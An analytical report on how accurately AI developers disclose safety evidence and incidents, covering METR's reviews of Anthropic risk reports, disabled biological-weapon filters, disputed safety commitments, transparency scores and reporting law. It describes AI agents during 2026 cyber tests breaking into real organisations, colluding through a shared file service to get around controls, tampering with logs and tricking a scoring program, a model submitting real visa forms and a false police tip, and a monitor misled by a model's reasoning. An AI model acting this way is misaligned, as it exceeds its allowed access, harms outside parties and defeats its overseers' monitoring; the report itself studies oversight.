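METR judged the report's evidence inadequate but accepted its conclusion because of METR's own tests and the lack of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field of research. A developer can thus reach a correct conclusion with a poor argument. The quality of the argument still matters to an overseer, because the same argument could lead to a wrong conclusion about a later model.

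METR published two versions of this review, one of the report as it stood and one that assumed Anthropic would make the expected changes. In the second version, METR no longer counts the survey error among its objections and explains it only in a footnote and the appendix. METR (2026) recommends reading the original, which is sensible because only the original's summary mentions the error.

### How independent these reviews were

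Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's two reviews in 2026 but didn't. Its only request about the text seems to have led METR to reword one minor point that revealed too much about how the company trains its models. METR was free to tell people that a review was under way, so a veto would probably have attracted attention. METR wants future agreements to let developers redact sensitive details but not block a review.

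Anthropic's arrangements appear better than most. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best current practice at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. They wrote that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information.

Other developers have begun to give similar access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR did its own risk assessment and didn't check documents the companies had published, so the report can't show how accurate those documents were.

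### An error that Anthropic found itself

METR reviewed only one part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026). It did not review the two sections on chemical and biological weapons, one of which turned out to contain a much more serious mistake than the survey result.

Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. In August 2026, it disclosed that these filters had been off for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access and held about 133 million exchanges with the models. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but had vetted many of them poorly.

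In February, while the filters were still off, Anthropic rated the risk very low. It now says the rating should have been low rather than very low, and that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that the change concerns known types of weapons.

The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious messages, so the company had no record of the problem. Even a completeness review of the February report could easily have missed it, because the reviewer would have found no flagged messages from these platforms and might have taken that as a good sign. Discovering the fault required testing the filters on the platform itself or checking the raw transcripts.

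After finding the gap, Anthropic had one of its models search all the messages that people had sent during the eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None reported |
| Deliberate attempts to break the safeguards ("red-teaming") | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All |

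Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts they read, though a handful could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

That is plausible, but the check was least thorough for the red-teaming transcripts, where a malicious user could most easily have gone unnoticed. Anthropic says that such a person could probably have got a red-teaming job with one of its vendors, and staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. Finding no clear misuse in a random sample of 30 is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with clear misuse in up to about 9 per cent of the full set, or roughly 35 transcripts. The search also depended on the model recognising harmful conversations.

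The company wrote that the discovery makes it more likely that there are "other, similar issues unknown to us". This inference is right. The February report was wrong because the people who wrote it did not know about a fault, and more cautious wording can't correct for a fault the writer doesn't know about.

The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists several further admissions from the August report. Anthropic said it had exposed the chain of thought to a good deal of grading pressure, trained a model directly on examples of misaligned behaviour during a production run, and let unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources run without monitoring. The first is the same kind of problem that METR had uncovered with its question a year earlier.

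No outside body with access to Anthropic's records reviewed the August report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, can request an external review but has not done so. Instead, Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The model's 24-minute review described the section it covered as largely faithful, but one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports", because a system for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly and some tests had leaked into the training data. The review also criticized Anthropic for redacting the whole account of an important incident when it could have published a more general version.

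This check was more ambitious than METR's in one respect, because the model could search for omissions in records that METR never saw. But Anthropic built the reviewer and decided which of its findings to publish. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said two of them would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time, but it published the report without doing so.

### Disputes over whether developers kept their own rules

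Outsiders without special access can compare what a company promised in its safety framework with what it later published. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks such cases. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the group, describes four of them.

| Developer | Critics' charge | Developer's reply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework requires for a model rated "High" in cybersecurity | The wording was ambiguous, and the safeguards were meant only for models that can also work alone for long periods |
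| Google | It published no new risk tests for an updated version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode in February 2026, despite a large rise in performance | The tests of the older Gemini 3 Pro still applied. Google later added that it had run further tests, which confirmed that the model was safe |
| xAI | It released Grok Code Fast 1 in 2025 although the model lied 71.9 per cent of the time on an honesty test, and the company's framework set a limit of 50 per cent | The limit did not apply to a model designed for coding |
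| Anthropic | It wrote a thin framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its detailed commitments in a voluntary policy, from which it then dropped the promise to pause development | Anthropic could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead" (said of the dropped promise) |

Critics and companies mostly agree about the facts in these cases. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard, and xAI did not contest the score. Most of the statements involved would have passed an accuracy review, because the disagreement is about what the rules require.

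An obvious weakness in OpenAI's reply is that the company said it had no robust way to measure whether a model can work alone for long periods. If the safeguards depend on that ability, OpenAI can't be confident that a model doesn't need them. Two outside commentators also found nothing ambiguous in the framework. Still, OpenAI may have intended the narrower meaning and worded the rule badly.

Google's case resembles the earlier example of tests run on the wrong version. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially increases performance. The updated Deep Think scored 84.6 per cent on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, though the comparison is imperfect because Deep Think uses more computation on each answer. But a week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on it. If so, Google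 had pointed to tests of a model that people were no longer using. Outsiders had no way to check Google's statement about further tests, though it could well be true.

xAI seems to have the weakest defence. The company had published its limit only a week before it released the coding model, and it published that version of its framework six months after its own deadline. An exception for coding models is hard to justify in any case, because people let such models act on their computers, where dishonesty can do real damage. xAI later released another model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, at 49 per cent. That recalls the pollution readings in Gujarat that auditors placed just below the legal limit, though a single score can't show whether anyone aimed for it.

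Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's voluntary policy, said its old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because they would have forced a costly slowdown if a model crossed certain thresholds. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but the remark is still a reason for overseers to be more sceptical of a reassuring test result when a bad one would have been expensive for the developer.

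A developer can also relieve this pressure by changing the threshold. Anthropic used to set its threshold for novel weapons at models that could "significantly help" a dangerous group, but now sets it at models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The August report says that Anthropic's models may give such groups significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The change may be reasonable, and thezvi accepts expert substitution as the primary scenario to examine but worries that Anthropic will ignore other routes. However, a regulator who read only that the model was below the threshold would not know that the definition had changed.

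Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that, according to reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. A company that promises less can more easily report truthfully that it has kept its promises.

### What the transparency scores measure

Several organisations score developers on how open they are. Researchers at Stanford and other universities run the best-known scheme, which gives companies points for disclosing specific information about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in the 2024 edition, though the researchers had changed some indicators and added new companies. xAI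 and the image company Midjourney got 14 points each, among the lowest scores in the index's history, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025).

Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) scores 13 companies. Seven wrote their own transparency reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. In the index's 2024 edition, companies that wrote reports revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. A developer can therefore gain many points by writing a report, without changing anything about its models.

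The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, had reviewers grade nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The reviewers used 37 indicators in six areas and a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

| Company | Score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | B- |
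| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

Information sharing is the largest of the six areas, with 10 of the 37 indicators. The other areas also reward companies for publicly describing their tests and policies, since the reviewers can't inspect the tests themselves. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) correctly notes that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform.

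A third review, by the non-profit Partnership on AI, examined how 13 developers document the effects of their models after release. It too used published material (more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports), according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026).

These schemes all measure disclosure, so a false statement can earn as much credit as a true one. A Gujarat auditor who filled in every line of the form with invented readings would have scored very well. Nobody scoring Anthropic's February report from public information could have known that the company's biological filters were off for thousands of contractors.

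The scores are still useful because a company has to publish a claim before outsiders can check it. If xAI had not set a numerical limit for dishonesty, nobody could have accused it of exceeding one. A high score is a reason to think that outsiders can check a developer's documents, but it is weak evidence that the documents would pass.

### Why the known errors don't give an error rate

The number of publicly known errors in a developer's documents depends on how many errors the documents contain, how many of them someone finds, and how many of those become public. Most of the errors described here come from Anthropic, but Anthropic has also published long risk reports, shown reviewers its private evidence and announced its own mistakes. Its larger count therefore doesn't necessarily make it the least reliable developer.

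Suppose one developer's documents contain 10 errors. Reviewers find five, and the company publishes all five. A second developer's documents contain 40 errors, but reviewers find only two and the company publishes one. The second developer will appear more accurate to the public, even though it made four times as many errors. A third developer that lets nobody check its documents will appear to have made none.

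The public record therefore can't be used to rank developers by accuracy or to calculate an error rate. METR listed problems without counting the factual statements it had checked, and most of its objections were about reasoning. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR picked out 15 important claims and found eight of them weak, which measures how well Anthropic argued for those claims. The Midas Project looks for violations, so its cases can't show how often companies comply. The filter failure was one omission in one report, and there is no count of the safeguards that Anthropic described correctly.

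All three of METR's reviews led Anthropic to revise its report or were expected to. This is the only simple count available, and it covers a tiny and unusual sample of three reports from one company that volunteered for review. As with the surveillance applications, a long document can easily contain a mistake without being unreliable overall.

Even a candid developer can disclose selectively. thezvi was pleasantly surprised by how much Anthropic admitted in August, assuming the company had not quietly left out the worst. That assumption matters because Anthropic redacted one incident in full, though it may have had good reasons.

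Anthropic said it disclosed its failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. According to The Next Web, no competitor had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The others may have checked and found their filters working, found a fault and not disclosed it, or not checked at all.

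## How AI incidents came to light and what was reported

Anyone can find a mistake in a system card years later, but an overseer receives an accurate account of an incident only if five steps succeed. Someone must notice the event and recognise it as an incident rather than ordinary test behaviour. The developer must then decide that it is reportable, report it, and describe it accurately. If 80% of the incidents reaching each step got through it, overseers would receive accurate accounts of about a third of all incidents (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

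In the summer and autumn of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had acted against real companies or public bodies during tests, though nobody had intended them to. Some of these incidents had gone unnoticed for months. The later reports are detailed enough to show where the reporting of several incidents stalled.

### Who noticed

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent (a model that carries out a long series of actions by itself) had broken into its systems. The programmer Simon Willison notes that Hugging Face did not yet know which model the attacker had used. It had already contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data.

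The attackers were OpenAI's agents, which had been inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July while trying to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the test on 19 July, but staff at first saw no link to Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. The two companies compared their evidence, and it matched. OpenAI told the public on 21 July in a statement it later updated twice (OpenAI, 2026).

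OpenAI therefore took about a week after the intrusion ended to discover that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence, so they might eventually have traced the attack without OpenAI's help. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether a developer would disclose a breach that nobody else could discover.

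Anthropic's disclosures are better evidence on that point. Alspach's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (2026) reports that Anthropic began reviewing the records of its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. The review covered more than 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did during a test. On 30 July Anthropic announced that three Claude models had accessed or interacted with the systems of three organisations. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026), Anthropic had told all three organisations, and two had not noticed anything. The models were supposed to be working in a simulation, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left them connected to the internet.

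In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found another set of tests that had been online by mistake. One of them contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January 2026. Nobody had noticed it for about seven months. METR had reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 in March, so neither the report nor the review could take the incident into account.

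The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found its own incident much faster. Its agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations from 25 to 28 July, according to the technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes. On 28 July, AISI noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that AISI found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real-world harm. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that AISI worked with the code-sharing site GitHub to notify the users its agents had contacted.

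In this case the government was the operator and reported its own incident. The *Incident Report* explains that AISI had deliberately given the models open internet access and disabled some safety filters to find out what the models could do.

Other developers also had incidents. On 4 August, OpenAI said that Irregular had found a test in which OpenAI's models broke into a real website that had the same name as the fictional target. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (CNN, August 2026) and *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, September 2026).

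The October disclosures described less dramatic behaviour. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. It submitted 20 incomplete applications this way, one in May and 19 in August. In July, another model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic discovered these events in late September.

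Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) write in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that Anthropic notified the State Department on 8 October and published a report the following day. A State Department official said that nobody had processed the applications and that the department's systems had not been compromised. The police criticised Anthropic for taking roughly two months to detect and report the false tip.

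| Event | When it happened | Who found it | Time until the operator knew | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face noticed the attack, and OpenAI later traced it to its own models | 9 days from the start | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| First three Claude incidents | Before the late July review | Anthropic, in old transcripts | Not known | 30 July |
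| Fourth Claude incident | January | Anthropic, in old transcripts | About 7 months | September |
| AISI's tests | 25 to 28 July | AISI, from unusual data transfers | Up to 3 days | Early August |
| False police tip | July | Anthropic | About 2 months | 9 October |
| Visa applications | May and August | Anthropic | About 4 months for the first | 9 October |

### What the searches of old records imply

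According to a common account of these months, developers found several incidents only because another company's disclosure made them look. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after OpenAI's disclosure, developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed before.

OpenAI's disclosure clearly led to the discovery of the first three Claude incidents. Anthropic said the disclosure prompted its review, and the dates fit. The link to the fourth is less direct, since Anthropic found it while preparing for an outside investigation of the first three. The disclosure did not lead to the discovery of the Hugging Face breach, which the victim noticed, or of AISI's incident, which AISI caught within days, although its staff may have been more alert after OpenAI's news. Meta and Google made their disclosures at a time consistent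 with OpenAI's having prompted them, but timing alone doesn't show that it did.

The four Claude incidents show that a developer can hold evidence of a serious event for months without knowing it. A company that has disclosed no incidents might have isolated its tests well, or it might never have read its transcripts.

Victims won't reliably report the incidents that developers don't. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure hadn't noticed the intrusions. Hugging Face noticed that it was being attacked but couldn't tell whose model was responsible. Four cases are too few to estimate how often victims detect such intrusions, but an overseer who waits for victims to complain will probably miss many.

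After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Capture-recapture, the method researchers used to estimate missing workplace injuries in Michigan, gives a rough idea of how many such incidents remain undiscovered. The first search found three incidents, and the second found those three plus one more. The estimated total is 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4, which would mean that Anthropic had found them all. But the method assumes independent searches, and these were far from independent. Both relied on Claude, so an incident that Claude tends to overlook would be missing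 from both counts. Anthropic also knew about all four incidents when it designed the second search.

The October disclosures show another limit. In September, Anthropic announced the result of the wide search of nearly half a billion transcripts. The result concerned only one kind of event at one level of severity, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that the search had left little to find. Later that month, Anthropic found the visa applications and the false police tip. These findings don't contradict the September statement, since an incomplete visa form is less serious than breaking into a company, and the wide search may not have covered those transcripts.

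The available counts can't be turned into a general rate of misbehaviour either. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 8 per cent of its runs, while the first three Claude incidents involved six runs among about 141,000 transcripts, or roughly one in 23,500. Much of the gap must come from differences between the tests, since AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and ran only two challenges. AISI also counted failed attempts, whereas Anthropic reported cases in which a model got into a real system. AISI's researchers traced its 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, so even these were not 19 separate events.

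### Signals that staff saw but did not act on

OpenAI had seen warning signs well before July. Its technical report describes several, which are the best available evidence on the second step, recognising an incident.

By 26 May, agents in a training run had accessed the internet without permission. Around the same time, an internal team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent exchanging messages with other agents through a shared file service that wasn't designed for messaging.

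On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to AI agents in a cybersecurity test, which were using the file service to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

The agents kept going, and on 4 July their activity caused the service to fail. Responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and told the supplier. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The agents got back onto the internet the next day, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

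Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but at the time of the July repair, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about it or see why it mattered. At Boeing, too, employees knew of an alarming test result that never reached the people who needed it. OpenAI's staff treated each event as a software fault and fixed it, but the more important fact was that many agents were cooperating to get around the company's controls.

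This mistake is easier to understand given how often models cheat in tests. OpenAI calls this kind of cheating a common problem in training and evaluation, and most of it is harmless. Stopping a test whenever an agent did something odd would halt many tests. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It now plans to specify which behaviours staff must escalate, who must be involved, and who can decide to stop a test or notify outsiders.

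OpenAI's models had been reaching the internet without permission for 55 days, counting from 26 May, before the company connected them to the breach. The one-week delay highlighted in early coverage was only the end of that period.

Automated monitors can fail to recognise an incident too. Anthropic tested whether a new monitor that reads a model's chain of thought would have caught the first three incidents. It would have missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers the most concerning. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to misclassify the incident as having no real stakes. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour. But a developer that uses AI to search its old transcripts should expect some of the worst ones to contain reasoning that makes the incident look harmless.

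### What counts as reportable

In the United States, California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force when these events happened. New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" in identical terms, so the same test will apply there from 2027. The definition has four categories:

1. Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
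2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and caused far less than a billion dollars in damage, so only the fourth category could apply. Soon after OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined that category's conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

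They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but might also just have used every available means to solve the task. The public information did not show whether the agents had tried to hide anything. The breach took place during an evaluation of hacking skills, but OpenAI had not designed the evaluation to elicit an attack on a real company, so that condition was arguably met. Increased catastrophic risk looked hardest to establish, because the attack showed that the models were capable but fell far short of an event that kills 50 people.

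California officials later said that the incident did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). By then, outside investigators had found evidence on one of the open questions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents had worked for days on ways to trick the scoring program into accepting false solutions, and had tried to tamper with logs. That looks much more like deception of the developer than anything known in July. It doesn't settle whether catastrophic risk had materially increased, so the officials' reading is still defensible. A developer deciding in July whether to file a report would not have had this evidence.

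The Claude incidents fit the fourth category even less well, since Anthropic says Claude never tried to conceal its actions. But judging deception took a lot of work in these incidents too. In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. By September, after rerunning the incidents with altered evidence and examining the models' internal activity, it no longer accepted that explanation. It found weak evidence that Mythos 5's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. If a developer with full access needs more than a month to form a view of what its model believed, a reporting rule that depends on deception will be hard to apply in the days after an event.

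None of the other 2026 incidents clearly met the California definition. The people who wrote the law disagreed about how broad it should have been. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, had earlier written a stronger bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, and now says the veto was a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

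The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill introduced after the breach, has the same gap. It names the Hugging Face incident as an example of AI evading human control. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill would require reports only of events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach happened during a structured test. The mismatch is probably because the bill was drafted before anyone had disclosed the breach, as one draft is dated 13 July.

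### Whom developers have to tell, and how soon

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | One of the four categories | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same four categories | 72 hours |
| EU code | A serious incident, which can be a serious cybersecurity breach without injuries | 2 to 15 days after learning of the model's role, depending on the harm, and 5 days for a cybersecurity breach |
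| US securities rules, for public companies | A cybersecurity incident that is material to investors | 4 business days after the company decides that it is material |
| White House demand of October 2026 | "Incidents involving their models" | "Immediately" |

The fixed deadlines all start when the developer discovers the incident, learns of its model's role or decides that the event matters, rather than on the day of the event. A developer could therefore discover a January incident in August and still meet every deadline. A company that monitors badly discovers fewer incidents and so has fewer deadlines to meet. These rules limit how long a company can withhold what it knows, but they don't directly pressure it to find out sooner.

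OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU authorities under the EU's rules, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI. California's law did not require a report. GovAI notes that the EU rules don't require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share what they learned with the rest of the industry.

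According to GovAI, the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, the developers themselves, companies that rogue agents had breached, and government evaluators. Several jurisdictions already had reporting rules, so GovAI takes this as a sign that the rules have important gaps. That inference is a little too quick, because reports to regulators are mostly confidential, so the public might not hear about an incident from the authorities even if the rules worked well. But California's interpretation of its own law supports GovAI's conclusion.

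New York's law will shorten the deadline without changing what developers must report. Matias and Zhang argue that the law's computing-power threshold is a poor measure of how much freedom an agent built on a model has. They also point out that a developer that releases a model's weights for anyone to download can't see or report most of what happens afterwards. They argue that the law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and propose making reports less burdensome to file.

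Developers have no general federal duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour, but Merken and Scarcella explain that other laws can apply when an incident causes ordinary kinds of harm. All 50 states require companies to notify people whose personal data has been exposed, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misrepresents the safety of its products.

Anthropic's October disclosure led the White House to demand more disclosure from the industry. Its new Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, told all AI companies that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm. It called this "not optional" and said it would not tolerate delayed notification. Curi and colleagues note that the task force did not define an incident or name a penalty. Its reporting threshold is the broadest as written, but it may have the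 least legal force.

Within days, three federal agencies issued guidance that included some definitions. It covers cases where an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. It also covers near misses, where such an incident was a foreseeable or imminent risk but didn't happen. The guidance is voluntary, but under its definitions OpenAI's staff would have had something to report by 27 June at the latest.

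### The case for narrow thresholds

A narrow rule has advantages. If every attempt to cheat in a test counted as a near miss, the authorities would have far more reports than they could read. The first stage of Anthropic's wide search flagged 9.2 million transcripts just for signs of internet access. If one in a thousand of those had been reportable, Anthropic alone would have filed 9,200 reports, and a small state office could easily have overlooked an important one.

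Injury and death are also easier to establish than deception or loss of control, so a developer can tell whether it has to report. During an emergency, the people who would write a detailed report are often needed to contain the damage.

A broad reporting duty can also discourage companies from looking for problems, because those that search most thoroughly will have the most to report. Candid reports are legally risky too. Hoefer points out that an account of what failed and what engineers knew at the time is as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

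Critics of the current thresholds reply that a report is of little use if it comes only after a disaster. Arnold and Llerena argue that if the law covers only deaths and enormous damage, most reports will describe events the government already knows about. They also object that the fourth category requires a report only when the developer knows that a model was deceptive and that risk has increased, which often only an investigation can establish. They accept that detailed reports are burdensome, so they propose requiring a short notice for a wide range of events, a fuller account once the emergency is over, and periodic summaries of less urgent matters.

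The critics have the better argument about current state laws. California's form has four items, including the date and a short description, so reporting each known 2026 incident would have taken almost no effort. Concern about the volume of reports is a good reason to sort events by severity and let developers report minor ones in bulk, but not to leave out a break-in at another company.

Reporting requirements may discourage developers from looking for incidents. This concern is harder to address, and widening the requirements without other measures could make the problem worse. The doctors and employers who fail to report known harms have at least had some contact with the patient or worker, but an AI developer can remain unaware of an incident by not reading its logs. GovAI proposes extending reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It would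 combine this with rules on which data developers must keep, better ways of tracing an agent to its operator, a trial of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly, and independent investigations of the most serious cases. Legal protection would reduce the legal risk of reporting what a developer finds, but it would do less for a company that mainly fears bad publicity.

### How the accounts changed

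In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI described its test environment as "highly isolated", credited its own security team with discovering the activity, and said that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack on its side. OpenAI did not mention the alerts in June and early July, or the unauthorised internet access in May. It issued the statement one day after making the connection and presented its findings as preliminary, and the people who wrote it may not have known about all the earlier events. A week later, OpenAI added that the agents had also used accounts on four other services, and that the "pre-release model" in the first statement was a research prototype it had never meant to release.

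The technical report is far more candid, but its introduction could still mislead readers. The introduction says that agents exploited a flaw to reach the internet "starting on July 8", which is when the events leading to the breach began, but the body of the report dates the first such access to May. A reviewer checking for accuracy would pass the sentence because the introduction is describing the July incident. Someone who read only the introduction would still think the problem had lasted days instead of weeks, although the introduction does mention early signals that could have triggered an earlier response.

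Anthropic's facts held up better than its interpretation of them. In July it called the Claude incidents closer to operational failures, which put most of the blame on the misconfigured tests. In September it blamed the models as well, for interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue and for taking reckless actions to finish a task. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. It said it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, which is a fair excuse. This suggests that overseers should treat the explanation in any early report as provisional, even when the facts are right.

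The accounts of the October events differ mainly in tone. The White House task force called them "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems", while the State Department official stressed that the applications came through a public form. Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) quotes the New York Times as reporting that Anthropic's agents had tried to gain access to a range of government websites. Anthropic's report confirmed several incidents but gave no details about the other agencies involved.

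A publicity stunt would not explain what is known about the summer's incidents. The missed warnings make OpenAI look careless, Hugging Face had called the FBI before it knew whose agents they were, and a government body also caught models from two of the companies behaving in similar ways. According to Out-Law, some commentators suspected that developers were exaggerating and that the disclosures were a stunt to show off powerful products. Developers do have some reason to make their models sound impressive.

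Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI, where they could check part of the company's account. They did not take payment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. The report added a good deal to the public account, including the finding that about 1,200 agents had used the message board.

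The outside researchers concentrated on 7 to 13 July, the period that OpenAI had defined as the incident. According to Redwood Research, the earlier events in training and the way OpenAI had investigated the breach were out of scope. The researchers could therefore say a lot about how the agents behaved, but very little about how the company had responded to the warnings. The security company CrowdStrike helped to validate OpenAI's key findings, but OpenAI had engaged it as an adviser. The list of missed warnings in OpenAI's report is embarrassing enough to be believable, but only OpenAI and its advisers can know whether it is complete.

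## Whether the surveillance record predicts how developers will report

Auditors have counted the errors in the FBI's sworn applications, but nobody has done the same for a developer's safety documents. It is therefore tempting to use the FBI's record as a forecast. The argument would run roughly as follows:

1. The overseer hears mainly from one party, which knows the facts and has an interest in the decision.
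2. When the FBI was in that position, an oath, criminal penalties and a required file of evidence did not prevent frequent errors.
3. Frontier developers face weaker checks than the FBI did.
4. Their reports should therefore contain at least as many errors.

The conclusion is plausible, but it also assumes that developers and FBI agents would make about the same number of errors before any checks. Suppose FBI agents make 6 errors per 100 statements and their checks catch half, which leaves 3. A developer that makes 2 errors per 100 statements and catches none will still produce a more accurate report. A developer that makes 10 and catches a fifth will leave 8. Nobody knows the real figures, even for the FBI, because the audit counted only the errors that remained after the checks.

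### Who can contradict a developer

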